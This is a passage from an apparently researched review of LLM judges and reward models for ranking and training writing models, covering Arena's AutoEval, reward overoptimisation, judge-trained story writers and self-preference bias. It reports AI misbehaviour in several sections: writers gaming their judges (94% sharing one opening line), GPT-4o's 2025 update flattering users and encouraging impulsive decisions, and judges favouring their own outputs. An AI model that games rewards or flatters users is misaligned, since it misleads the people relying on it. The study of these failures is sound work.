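| Sharpness, β | Fixed at 0.3 | Fitted to human votes |

The newer votes don't explain most of the gap. When *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* repeated its experiment on the newer set, its errors were 17 to 31 points. Holding β fixed may not have added much to JudgeArena's error either, because judges that gave a single grade from 0 to 10 in the other project had fitted β values of 0.28 to 0.43.

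The number of comparisons probably matters more. JudgeArena had 100 per model, and the other experiment had about 455. In a test of smaller samples, the typical error of the calibrated method fell from 86 points with five comparisons per model to 19 with 200. The two experiments differed in more than one of these conditions, so the figures can't show that one method is three times as accurate as the other.

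JudgeArena also shows that strong, closely matched models are hard to order. In a separate test on the 20 models with the most votes, the judges' κ ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, and their Spearman correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. One judge, a version of Gemma 4 31B, had a correlation of 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.91. When Lushtaku and colleagues labelled 200 comparisons themselves, their κ with the voters was only 0.2, so much of the disagreement between judges and voters may reflect disagreement among people.

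### Arena's AutoEval

Arena now uses a reward model to rate new models before enough people have voted on them. The service, called AutoEval, takes prompts and pairs of replies from the live site and replaces one reply in each pair with the new model's. A scalar reward model trained on millions of Arena votes scores both replies and converts the gap into the probability that the new model's reply would win. If the probability is 71%, the new model gets 0.71 of a vote and its opponent gets 0.29.

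Finally, Arena combines these fractional votes with the human votes on all the other models and fits the ratings as usual. If the new model averaged 0.53 of a vote against opponents rated 1500, its rating would be about 1521. The opponents' ratings still depend mainly on human votes, so the reward model's errors mostly affect the new model's rating. The process takes under an hour, and Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until there are enough human votes to check it.

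To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate all the models released afterwards. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live ratings. However, a high correlation across many models is only weak evidence that the reward model ranks close rivals correctly. With 40 models, swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the table would still give a Spearman correlation of 0.996.

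Arena's test on pairs, which covered more than 40 models, is more informative. AutoEval picked the higher-rated model over 90% of the time when the live ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Below 5 points, the live votes couldn't separate the models either. AutoEval could therefore tell a new leader from the tenth-placed model in the creative-writing table, but it couldn't rank the top four. Arena reports results only for text as a whole, so the reward model might do better or worse on creative writing.

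Training on Arena's own votes probably explains much of this success. If voters prefer long replies, the reward model learns to score them higher to the same degree, so the preference doesn't show up as bias when Arena compares the two rankings. A general-purpose judge has biases of its own. Arena says its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

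However, Arena was testing its own product against its own voters, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The test shows that AutoEval can predict how those voters will rate new models, at least for the months after its training data end, but it provides no evidence about other readers. If Arena's voters shared the lay readers' liking for prompted AI prose, a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly would rank that prose above human writing, while the MFA readers ranked it below. Voters' tastes also change, as Arena acknowledges, so the reward model needs new votes to stay accurate.

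### Questions with right answers

The most favourable evidence for ranking by comparison comes from tasks where a program can check the order. In *Correct Looks Better*, an ICML paper, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so every model had to write out an answer. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared two answers at a time, without the answer key, and chose the one it was more confident was correct.

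Bradley–Terry rankings based on gpt-oss-20b's choices had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on four of the five benchmarks and put 6% to 9% of the pairs of models in the wrong order. On the fifth, a test of obscure facts called SimpleQA, 20% were in the wrong order. But gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself, and 38% of the pairs were in the wrong order when it marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing two. Remeli and Hardt had made the task somewhat easier by removing models within one percentage point of another in accuracy, but restoring them on the mathematics benchmark lowered the Kendall correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82.

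In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner. The ranking can still put the more accurate model first. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%, independently of each other. Only A is right on 28% of questions, only B is right on 18%, and both are right or both wrong on the other 54%. A judge that is 90% accurate when only one answer is right, and picks at random otherwise, prefers A 54% of the time. To reverse the order, the judge would have to choose B on more than 57% of the questions where both are right or both wrong.

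In practice, the undecided comparisons also favoured the more accurate models. One reason was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then keeps repeating itself. Another judge, o3, chose the first of two answers 65% of the time when neither had an added echo, 29% when they added one to the first answer, and 81% when they added one to the second. Models that echoed tended to make more mistakes, so penalising the echo helped the ranking. The echo had no clear effect when only one answer was right.

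These conditions are much less likely to hold for stories. A correct answer to a sum is correct for every reader, and a competent judge can recognise it whatever the style. If two stories are both free of errors, the judge can compare only their literary qualities, and readers disagree about those.

In fiction, surface features may also lead a judge to prefer the worse story, because polished, elaborate prose isn't necessarily a sign of quality in the way that an echo is a sign of a wrong answer. On the Synthetic Mirror pairs, where GPT-4o almost always contradicted the experts, more comparisons would only have made the reversed order more certain. Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to tasks with right answers, and they did not test models that developers had optimised to win comparisons.

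## What happens when a model is trained for the score

Most of the agreement figures so far come from texts that were not selected, or written by a model trained, to score well with the judge. A developer who uses a reward model to choose texts or train a writer favours high-scoring texts, which include both good texts and texts that the reward model overrates. If the overrated texts come to predominate, the score stays high while true quality falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it happened with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

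### Picking the best of n

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n texts for one prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the text's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 texts will then score about 2.5 points above average. Half of that comes from quality and half from error, so the score overstates the chosen text's quality by about 1.25 points.

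Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, with score and quality both measured from their averages:

expected quality = score × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the error. Under this rule, searching more texts always improves quality, but by less than it raises the scores. The highest-scoring of 100 texts would be 1.77 points better than average, compared with 1.25 for the highest-scoring of 16.

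Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are larger among the highest-scoring answers. Length can cause this. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a hard search for high scores will then find answers far longer than any in those pairs. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

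The usual measure of how hard a search has pushed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. It is the average, over the texts that come out of the search, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each text has become. For best-of-n selection it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

A text that scores higher than a share u of the model's output wins only if the other n − 1 texts all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore multiplies the text's probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor, averaged over all the winners, is log n − (n − 1)/n, or a little less if the model sometimes writes the same text twice. That average is 0.6 for the best of 4, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so best-of-n selection stays fairly close to the original model unless n is very large.

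### A large reward model in place of readers

Measuring quality throughout a long search would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and searched for replies that the small models scored highly. They then scored the same replies with the gold model, treating its scores as true quality, to measure how much the search had improved quality.

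The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β · log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at a divergence of 4, or about the best of 150 texts. The gain would be gone at a divergence of 16, but reaching that would take the best of about 24 million texts. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences, because each step starts from the policy the last step produced.

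Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the search could go further before quality fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

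The method's weakness is that the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Real labels sometimes differ from what people want, for example when someone picks an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out such errors.

The same pattern appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length cannot have been the only cause.

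### Training story writers with judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 LitBench pairs. It agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used this judge to relabel about 22,000 pairs of human stories, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the relabelled pairs.

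Each size of judge came in two versions. One learned to answer immediately with the letter of the better story. The other reasoned before answering and learned by trial and error, receiving a reward whenever its verdict matched the gold judge's.

Each judge then trained a writer. For every prompt, the writer produced two new stories and the judge compared them in both orders. Training reduced this loss:

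loss = −log σ(λ · [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability the writer gives a story, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The formula is the loss for a scalar reward model, with the score replaced by λ times the logarithm of π/π₀, the factor by which training has changed the story's probability. A larger λ (β in the paper) keeps the writer closer to its starting point.

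On fixed pairs of human stories, the judges that reasoned first matched the gold judge more often at every size. A judge with 4 billion parameters was right on 60.0% of pairs before training, 64.7% after learning to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after learning by trial and error. The smaller gain from imitation may explain why Fein and colleagues, whose models learned that way, found that explanations lowered accuracy.

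Judges that answered immediately (direct judges) were better trainers than reasoning judges. The table shows the lead of the writer trained by the direct judge over the writer trained by the reasoning judge, based on each writer's highest rating from the gold judge.

| Writer (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
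| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The writer trained against the direct judge led in seven of the eight settings, and its average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points. With a lead that size, the gold judge would prefer its story 67% of the time. Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero, but they reflect only the uncertainty from which comparisons were chosen. Each row of the table comes from one training run per judge. Four of the eight settings also use judges of the same size, apparently the same two, so a quirk in either one could affect half the results.

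A writer's highest rating is also partly luck, like the score of the best private variant on a leaderboard. The researchers rated each writer about 47 times during training, and ratings could change a lot between checks. In a related set of runs, one writer lost 76 points in ten steps while another gained 128. Averaging each writer's five best ratings should reduce the luck, and on that measure the direct judges are still ahead in the same seven settings, by 107 points on average.

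Those related runs also contain a clear case of overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, a reasoning judge's rating of the writer it was training rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold judge's rating of the same writer fell from 803 to 501. The two judges use different scales, so only the directions can be compared. The fall means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's stories 85% of the time. Writers trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, and those trained by direct judges lost an average of 60.

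Even among reasoning judges, a more accurate judge did not always train a better writer. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. They suspect that a judge rewarded only for its final verdict can learn reasoning that works on human stories but fails on the new stories a writer model produces as it trains. They did not test this. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges were also trained by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning was the problem.

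### The same opening line

Raychev and colleagues examined stories that the writer trained with the direct judge produced when its rating was highest. Both models had 4 billion parameters. Although the stories answered different prompts, 94% began with the same line.

The training method has no way to discourage repeated openings. The judge compares two stories written for the same prompt, so once nearly every story opens the same way, the opening can't decide which one wins. A first line that helps one story win can therefore spread to every prompt, and a judge that sees only one pair at a time can't detect the repetition. Arena voters miss it too, because each reads only a few of the model's replies. Writing models trained with reasoning judges also converged on a style, though they repeated fewer lines in this setting.

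### How much the gold judge's ratings are worth

No person compared the trained writers' stories. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on human stories, and its 79% accuracy is also for human stories. The LitBench model had scored close to chance on pairs that included machine text. The gold judge also belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the smaller judges and the writers, and it answers immediately, like the judges that did best.

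To check the result, Raychev and colleagues gave 80 pairs of stories to a second judge, a larger Qwen3 model. It chose the direct judge's writer 42 times, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. They rightly call this inconclusive. But the gold judge's ratings imply that the direct judge's writer should have won about 60 of the 80, so the second judge's choices show a much smaller difference, if any. In the setting with the repeated opening line, the second judge chose the direct judge's writer only 17 times out of 40.

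A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs seems to be a poor guide to how well it will train a model. It is still unclear whether models trained with direct judges write better stories.

### What voters thought of trained models

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did have people judge the results, though for general chat instead of stories. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different popular reward model. The original model wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the replies, and its copy learned by DPO to prefer the highest-scoring reply to each prompt over one of the others. The researchers then placed the nine copies and the untrained original on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

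The original model scored 1178. The best of the nine trained copies scored 1216, which means it should beat the original in 55% of votes. Four of the copies scored between 1172 and 1176, no higher than the original. One of these four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models. All nine reward models were chosen because they did well on RewardBench, and among these strong models a higher RewardBench score went with a worse result after training.

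Frick and colleagues then looked for a cheaper test that would have predicted the ratings. Their collection of tests, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 earlier arena votes. Pair accuracy on those votes was the best predictor, with a reported overall correlation of 0.77. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only nine models (the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95), and selecting the best of many measures tends to inflate the correlation.

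Ranking agreement had almost no relation to the outcome of training. A judge's errors on single replies can cancel out when it ranks 20 chatbots, but in training all the replies come from one model, which learns something wrong from every wrong verdict. A judge that is good enough to rank chatbots may therefore work poorly for training one.

A reward model's performance in its weakest category also predicted the result better than its average performance did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward model is weak.

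### When a benchmark predicts the result

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, mostly on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics, code and factual questions. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, where the benchmark was much less informative. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60, so beyond a modest level a better score brought no further gain. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different line of models than the policy, or had learned from different prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They advise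 developers to apply the method behind a successful reward model to their own model, instead of using the top-scoring reward model as it is.

Two other studies suggest that how well a benchmark predicts results also depends on who labels it and which readers it represents. In *Cheems* (2025), people scored 32 replies to each of 87 Chinese prompts, and the researchers checked how good a reply each reward model would have picked. A benchmark with human labels predicted this better than versions labelled by GPT-4o. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tried to predict how well reward models would serve individual users' preferences. Its own benchmark did better than two alternatives, but its Spearman correlations were only 0.26 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.37 with those of reinforcement learning. These values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, and if only six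 were compared, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Readers' verdicts on a trained storyteller

The most favourable evidence from human judges on fiction comes from Li and colleagues at Alibaba. They used their generative reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter model that continues a story from an outline and character profiles. Annotators then compared its continuations with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

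| Opponent | Trained model wins | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A version trained with a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

If each tie counts as half a win for each model, the trained model leads the starting model by about 214 Elo points. A model can evidently learn to write stories that people like better even from a judge that disagrees with professionals on almost a third of pairs, because training averages the judge's verdicts over thousands of stories.

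The reward model's accuracy did matter here. The scalar reward model had agreed with the screenwriters only 54.1% of the time, and the model trained with it scored 172 points below the one trained with the generative reward model. That would put it just 42 points above the starting model, if all three scores are on the same scale. Part of the 172-point gap came from a better training method, but when Li and colleagues used the same method with both reward models, the model trained with the generative one still won 62.7% of comparisons.

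The developers reported these results themselves and gave little information about the annotators. Li and colleagues had also already trained their model on a large collection of fiction and on excerpts from published novels, which partly explains its win over Gemini. Above all, the annotators compared one pair of stories at a time, so their judgements would not have revealed whether the model kept reusing the same opening line or plot. The paper reports no measure of variety.

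### Training on users' approval

A policy can overoptimise for people's votes as well as for a reward model's predictions of them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts, and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

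OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

More votes of the same kind would not have helped, because the update was doing well on them. Gao and colleagues' experiment left out this gap between what people choose in the moment and what they want. The gap could affect fiction too. A reader who gives a thumbs-up to a moving final paragraph may still tire of a model that ends every story with one.

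OpenAI changed several things at once and its longer account gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the feedback buttons. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and the system prompt. The longer account adds that OpenAI will test for flattery before each release and hold back a model if testers object, even when the measurements look good.

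### What the remedies achieve

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping training early. With or without the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, a tight limit did more harm than good. Across five values of λ, the gold judge's highest rating was 357 with the strictest limit and 1122 with the loosest. These runs were shorter and may have ended before a decline set in, so limits may still be useful. But the result does show that a limit can hold back quality, and that there is no standard distance at which quality begins to fall.

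Stopping at the right moment would have avoided a 302-point drop in the worst of the runs described above. The drop did not show in the ratings from the judge used to train the writer, which were still rising. A developer therefore needs a separate measure of quality to decide when to stop, and picking the best checkpoint by that measure inflates the checkpoint's score on it as well.

The benefit of using a larger reward model is the best documented, since it appeared in both experiments. In Raychev and colleagues' runs, each doubling of the judge's size went with a gain of about 136 points for direct judges and 116 for reasoning judges, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, and the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion. However, both experiments measured the benefit with a gold model,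 so part of the gain may have come from larger judges imitating that model better.

Fresh human labels should help because they teach the reward model about the texts that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra

β · d · log k

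With the invented values of α and β from before and a distance of 5, four rounds would raise the gold score from 2.4 to 3.8. This prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. The rounds would not reduce the random error that lowers quality from the start. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. If each round needed that many new ones, paying MFA readers $7.50 per comparison would cost $15,000 a round.

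Averaging several reward models removes the errors that they do not share. In the best-of-16 example, one reward model gained 1.25 points of quality out of a possible 1.77. Averaging five equally good models would gain about 1.5 if their errors correlated at 0.21, the figure that Hossain and colleagues measured for LLM judges. Adding more models could not raise the gain above about 1.6. The figures for averaging come from arithmetic, not an experiment, and assume that the errors are unrelated to the score. If all five models overrate long or ornate prose, searching hard for a high average score will still turn up such prose. Asking one judge several times helps less. Raychev and colleagues took the majority of 5 or 16 verdicts from the same reasoning judge, and accuracy improved only modestly.

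None of these remedies directly addresses the loss of variety. A diversity term would, by lowering the reward for a story that resembles the model's other stories. To catch a repeated opening line, it would have to compare stories across prompts, because two stories for the same prompt may share a line for good reasons. Raychev and colleagues did not train with such a term, so their results don't show how many rating points the model would lose. Loss of variety is much easier to measure than to fix, since a simple count of first lines revealed the 94%.

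## When the same kind of model writes and judges

Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models as the story writers, the judges that trained them and the gold judge that rated them. EQ-Bench uses a Claude judge to rank Claude models. Such overlaps are common because developers use the strongest models for both writing and judging. The overlap makes it hard to tell whether a high score reflects good writing or a similarity between the writer and the judge.

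### Four kinds of overlap

The writer and judge overlap most when a model scores its own text. If it scores that text higher than the quality warrants, which is called self-preference, it rises in the ranking. A judge may also favour other models from its family, which helps developers with several models on the leaderboard. This is harder to notice because the judge itself may not be on the leaderboard.

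A less visible overlap arises when a developer trains a writer on text that the judge wrote. The writer comes to resemble the judge, even if different companies built them. *Preference Leakage* (2026) treats this as contamination of the test. A writer can also learn from the judge's verdicts, and its score then partly measures how well it has learned that judge's preferences. For example, selfhypnosis-ai's small judge learned from labels by EQ-Bench's Claude judges. If a developer trained a writer with this small judge and then entered it on EQ-Bench, its score would no longer be an independent measure of its writing.

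Finally, a judge may prefer machine prose in general to human prose. A ranking that contains only machines may be unaffected, but comparisons between machines and people become misleading. A developer who trained a model with such a judge would also make the model's prose less like human prose.

### Same text, different judge

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own text. But a good writer wins often with any judge, so this mostly measures quality. A better measure keeps the texts the same and changes the judge:

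family preference = own family's judge's win rate for the texts − other judges' win rate for the same texts

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four families of open-weight models. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 general prompts. No judge saw its own answers. If a judge's choice changed with the order, each answer got half a win.

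| Family | Win rate with its own family's judge | Win rate with the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The Llama difference comes from unrounded figures.) With the answers held fixed, Qwen's and Yi's judges both favoured their own families by 7.6 points. Simply comparing each judge's score for its own family with its average for the others gives very different results, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% and the other families' answers an average of 46.0%, so it seems to favour its own family by 16 points. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it seems to have no preference.

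The average over the four families is 6.7 points, enough to give one of two equally good models a lead of about 47 Elo points. The effect may be larger on pairs where a judge chooses consistently. Judges reversed their choice on 55% of pairs when the order changed, and counting those pairs as ties hides any preference. The average on the remaining pairs was 21 points, but Awuni and colleagues warn that these pairs are a selected group and that some judges contributed far more of them than others.

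### Eight models rank each other

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea with ranks. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had submitted to a medical search service, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26).

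The table shows four of them. The first two columns follow from the win rates and rank differences in the paper. The last is the gap between the score each judge gives its own answers and the scores the other judges give them, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other judges | Places gained | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
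| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |

Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them much higher than those judges did because it lowered its competitors' scores even more. Claude Opus 5 had little room to show self-preference on this measure, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. It could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much.

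Judges from the same family placed the family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say that they cannot separate this from self-preference, because each of the two family judges wrote one of the answers. However, both effects can be estimated from their averages. If a judge places its own answer a places higher than unrelated judges do, and its sibling's answer b places higher, the family figure is the average of the two, so (a + b)/2 = 1.27. The self-preference figure compares each judge with the seven others, including its sibling, so a − b/7 = 1.22. This gives about 1.4 for a and 1.2 for b, so the models favoured their siblings' answers almost as much as their own.

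In a second test, the same models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. Judges ranked their own model's conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than other judges did, depending on how much of the conversation they saw. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so it compares the judges only with one another.

### Bias or shared taste

Qwen's judge chose Qwen's answers 62% of the time and the other judges chose them 54% of the time, but this difference doesn't show which judges are wrong. If readers would also choose Qwen's answers 62% of the time, its judge is right and the others underrate it, whereas a rate of 50% among readers would mean that all four judges overrate Qwen, its own judge most. A writer and judge from the same model family may have learned the same taste from the same data, and readers may or may not share it.

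Human labels can settle this only if the calculation uses them to check the judge. Awuni and colleagues had two researchers label 400 pairs, and they agreed on 266. Adding the agreed label to the statistical model as a measure of quality barely changed the estimated family preference, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. Awuni and colleagues take this as evidence that quality does not explain the effect. But all four judges saw the same pairs, so each pair's label was the same for every judge and could not have explained a difference between them, whether or not the related judge was closer to the human view.

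A similar problem affects Mikhailov and colleagues' measurement. They calculated how much more often a judge chose a related model's responses than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated control judges. With J, C and H as the shares chosen by the judge, the controls and the humans, this is

(J − H) − (C − H) = J − C

The human share cancels out, except where unreadable verdicts left the judges with slightly different sets of comparisons. The result was between 5.2 and 11.0 points for nine of the twelve pairings of judge and writer, and negative for the other three, including Llama 3.3 70B judging its own responses (−3.2). These figures show that related judges usually differ from unrelated ones, but not that the related judges are further from human judgement.

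A more direct test would take the pairs in which people preferred the other text and count how often the judge still chose its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did something close to this with requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas". Twelve models wrote answers and judged whether each requirement was met. The measure of self-preference was

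ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passed) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passed)

A judge that passed 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' would have a ratio of 1.5. On instructions like the one about commas, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On code, where the requirements were hidden tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so that ratio comes from a small number of mistakes.

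These failures are real errors, so they can't be attributed to shared taste. They may still have a cause other than self-preference, since a model that wrote faulty code because it misunderstood the problem may misunderstand it again when judging. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted after they controlled for task difficulty and judge quality.

### How much of it is real

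Several researchers think that most reported self-preference is a measurement error. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises their case. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models favour their own answers more, but that much of this is because those answers are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges that cannot tell which answer is better.

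Uncertainty can look like self-preference. Suppose a judge faces questions too hard for it, each with one right and one wrong answer. It chooses the wrong answer 55% of the time when it wrote that answer, and 50% of the time when another model did. The 55% alone looks like strong self-preference, but only 5 of those percentage points depend on who wrote the answer. The other 50, or 91% of the total, come from guessing.

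Chae and colleagues tested the sceptical view on a creative task in which models wrote no prose. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, and the models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models had recognisable habits, since a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

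Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for each author's quality and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, Chae and colleagues found a difference of 0.003 points. With all ten judges included, the difference was 0.18 points, although a second analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant self-preference.

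Every judge saw the same texts, so better writing cannot explain the results of Awuni and Ansari's groups. Uncertainty might explain some of them. A judge that often guesses will rank any text closer to the middle, which raises its own texts if they are weak. Yi's judge gave Yi's weak answers 49.7%, about what guessing would give, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Guessing may also explain why Qwen 3.5 122B moved its own answers from 6.6 towards the middle rank of 4.5. But it cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers from 4.7 to 1.7, well past the middle.

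Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule out both explanations. They compared only answers of nearly equal quality and first tested whether each judge could recognise large differences. Even so, more capable models often showed more self-preference. However, two language models decided which answers counted as equal, meaning within a quarter of a point out of ten. Three experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the models on 80% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. The sceptics are therefore probably right about simple win rates, but related judges do seem to add some bias.

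### Subjective criteria and stories

Self-preference seems to be stronger on matters of taste. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, it averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with requirements written by people, Pombal and colleagues similarly found more self-preference on requirements about communication than on those about accuracy. Self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4. Other judges were harsher on their own answers, with a ratio of 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick. The HealthBench judges were checked against a majority vote of five language models, so these figures again compare language models' judgements with each other.

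The evidence closest to fiction is mixed. In Chae and colleagues' study, the judges showed little or no self-preference on story ingredients, which are a matter of taste. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used three judges to compare advice to story writers. The judges were larger relatives of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that had written most of the advice, and the researchers describe their preferences for their own families as minor. In one of the main results, the judges ranked advice from a trained Gemma model above advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five people with writing or editing experience also rated the Gemma advice higher for constructiveness, at 3.69 out of 5 compared with 3.19.

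No judge in these experiments compared finished stories by its own model with finished stories by other models. Self-preference could be stronger for finished stories than for story ingredients, because a story also contains its author's wording.

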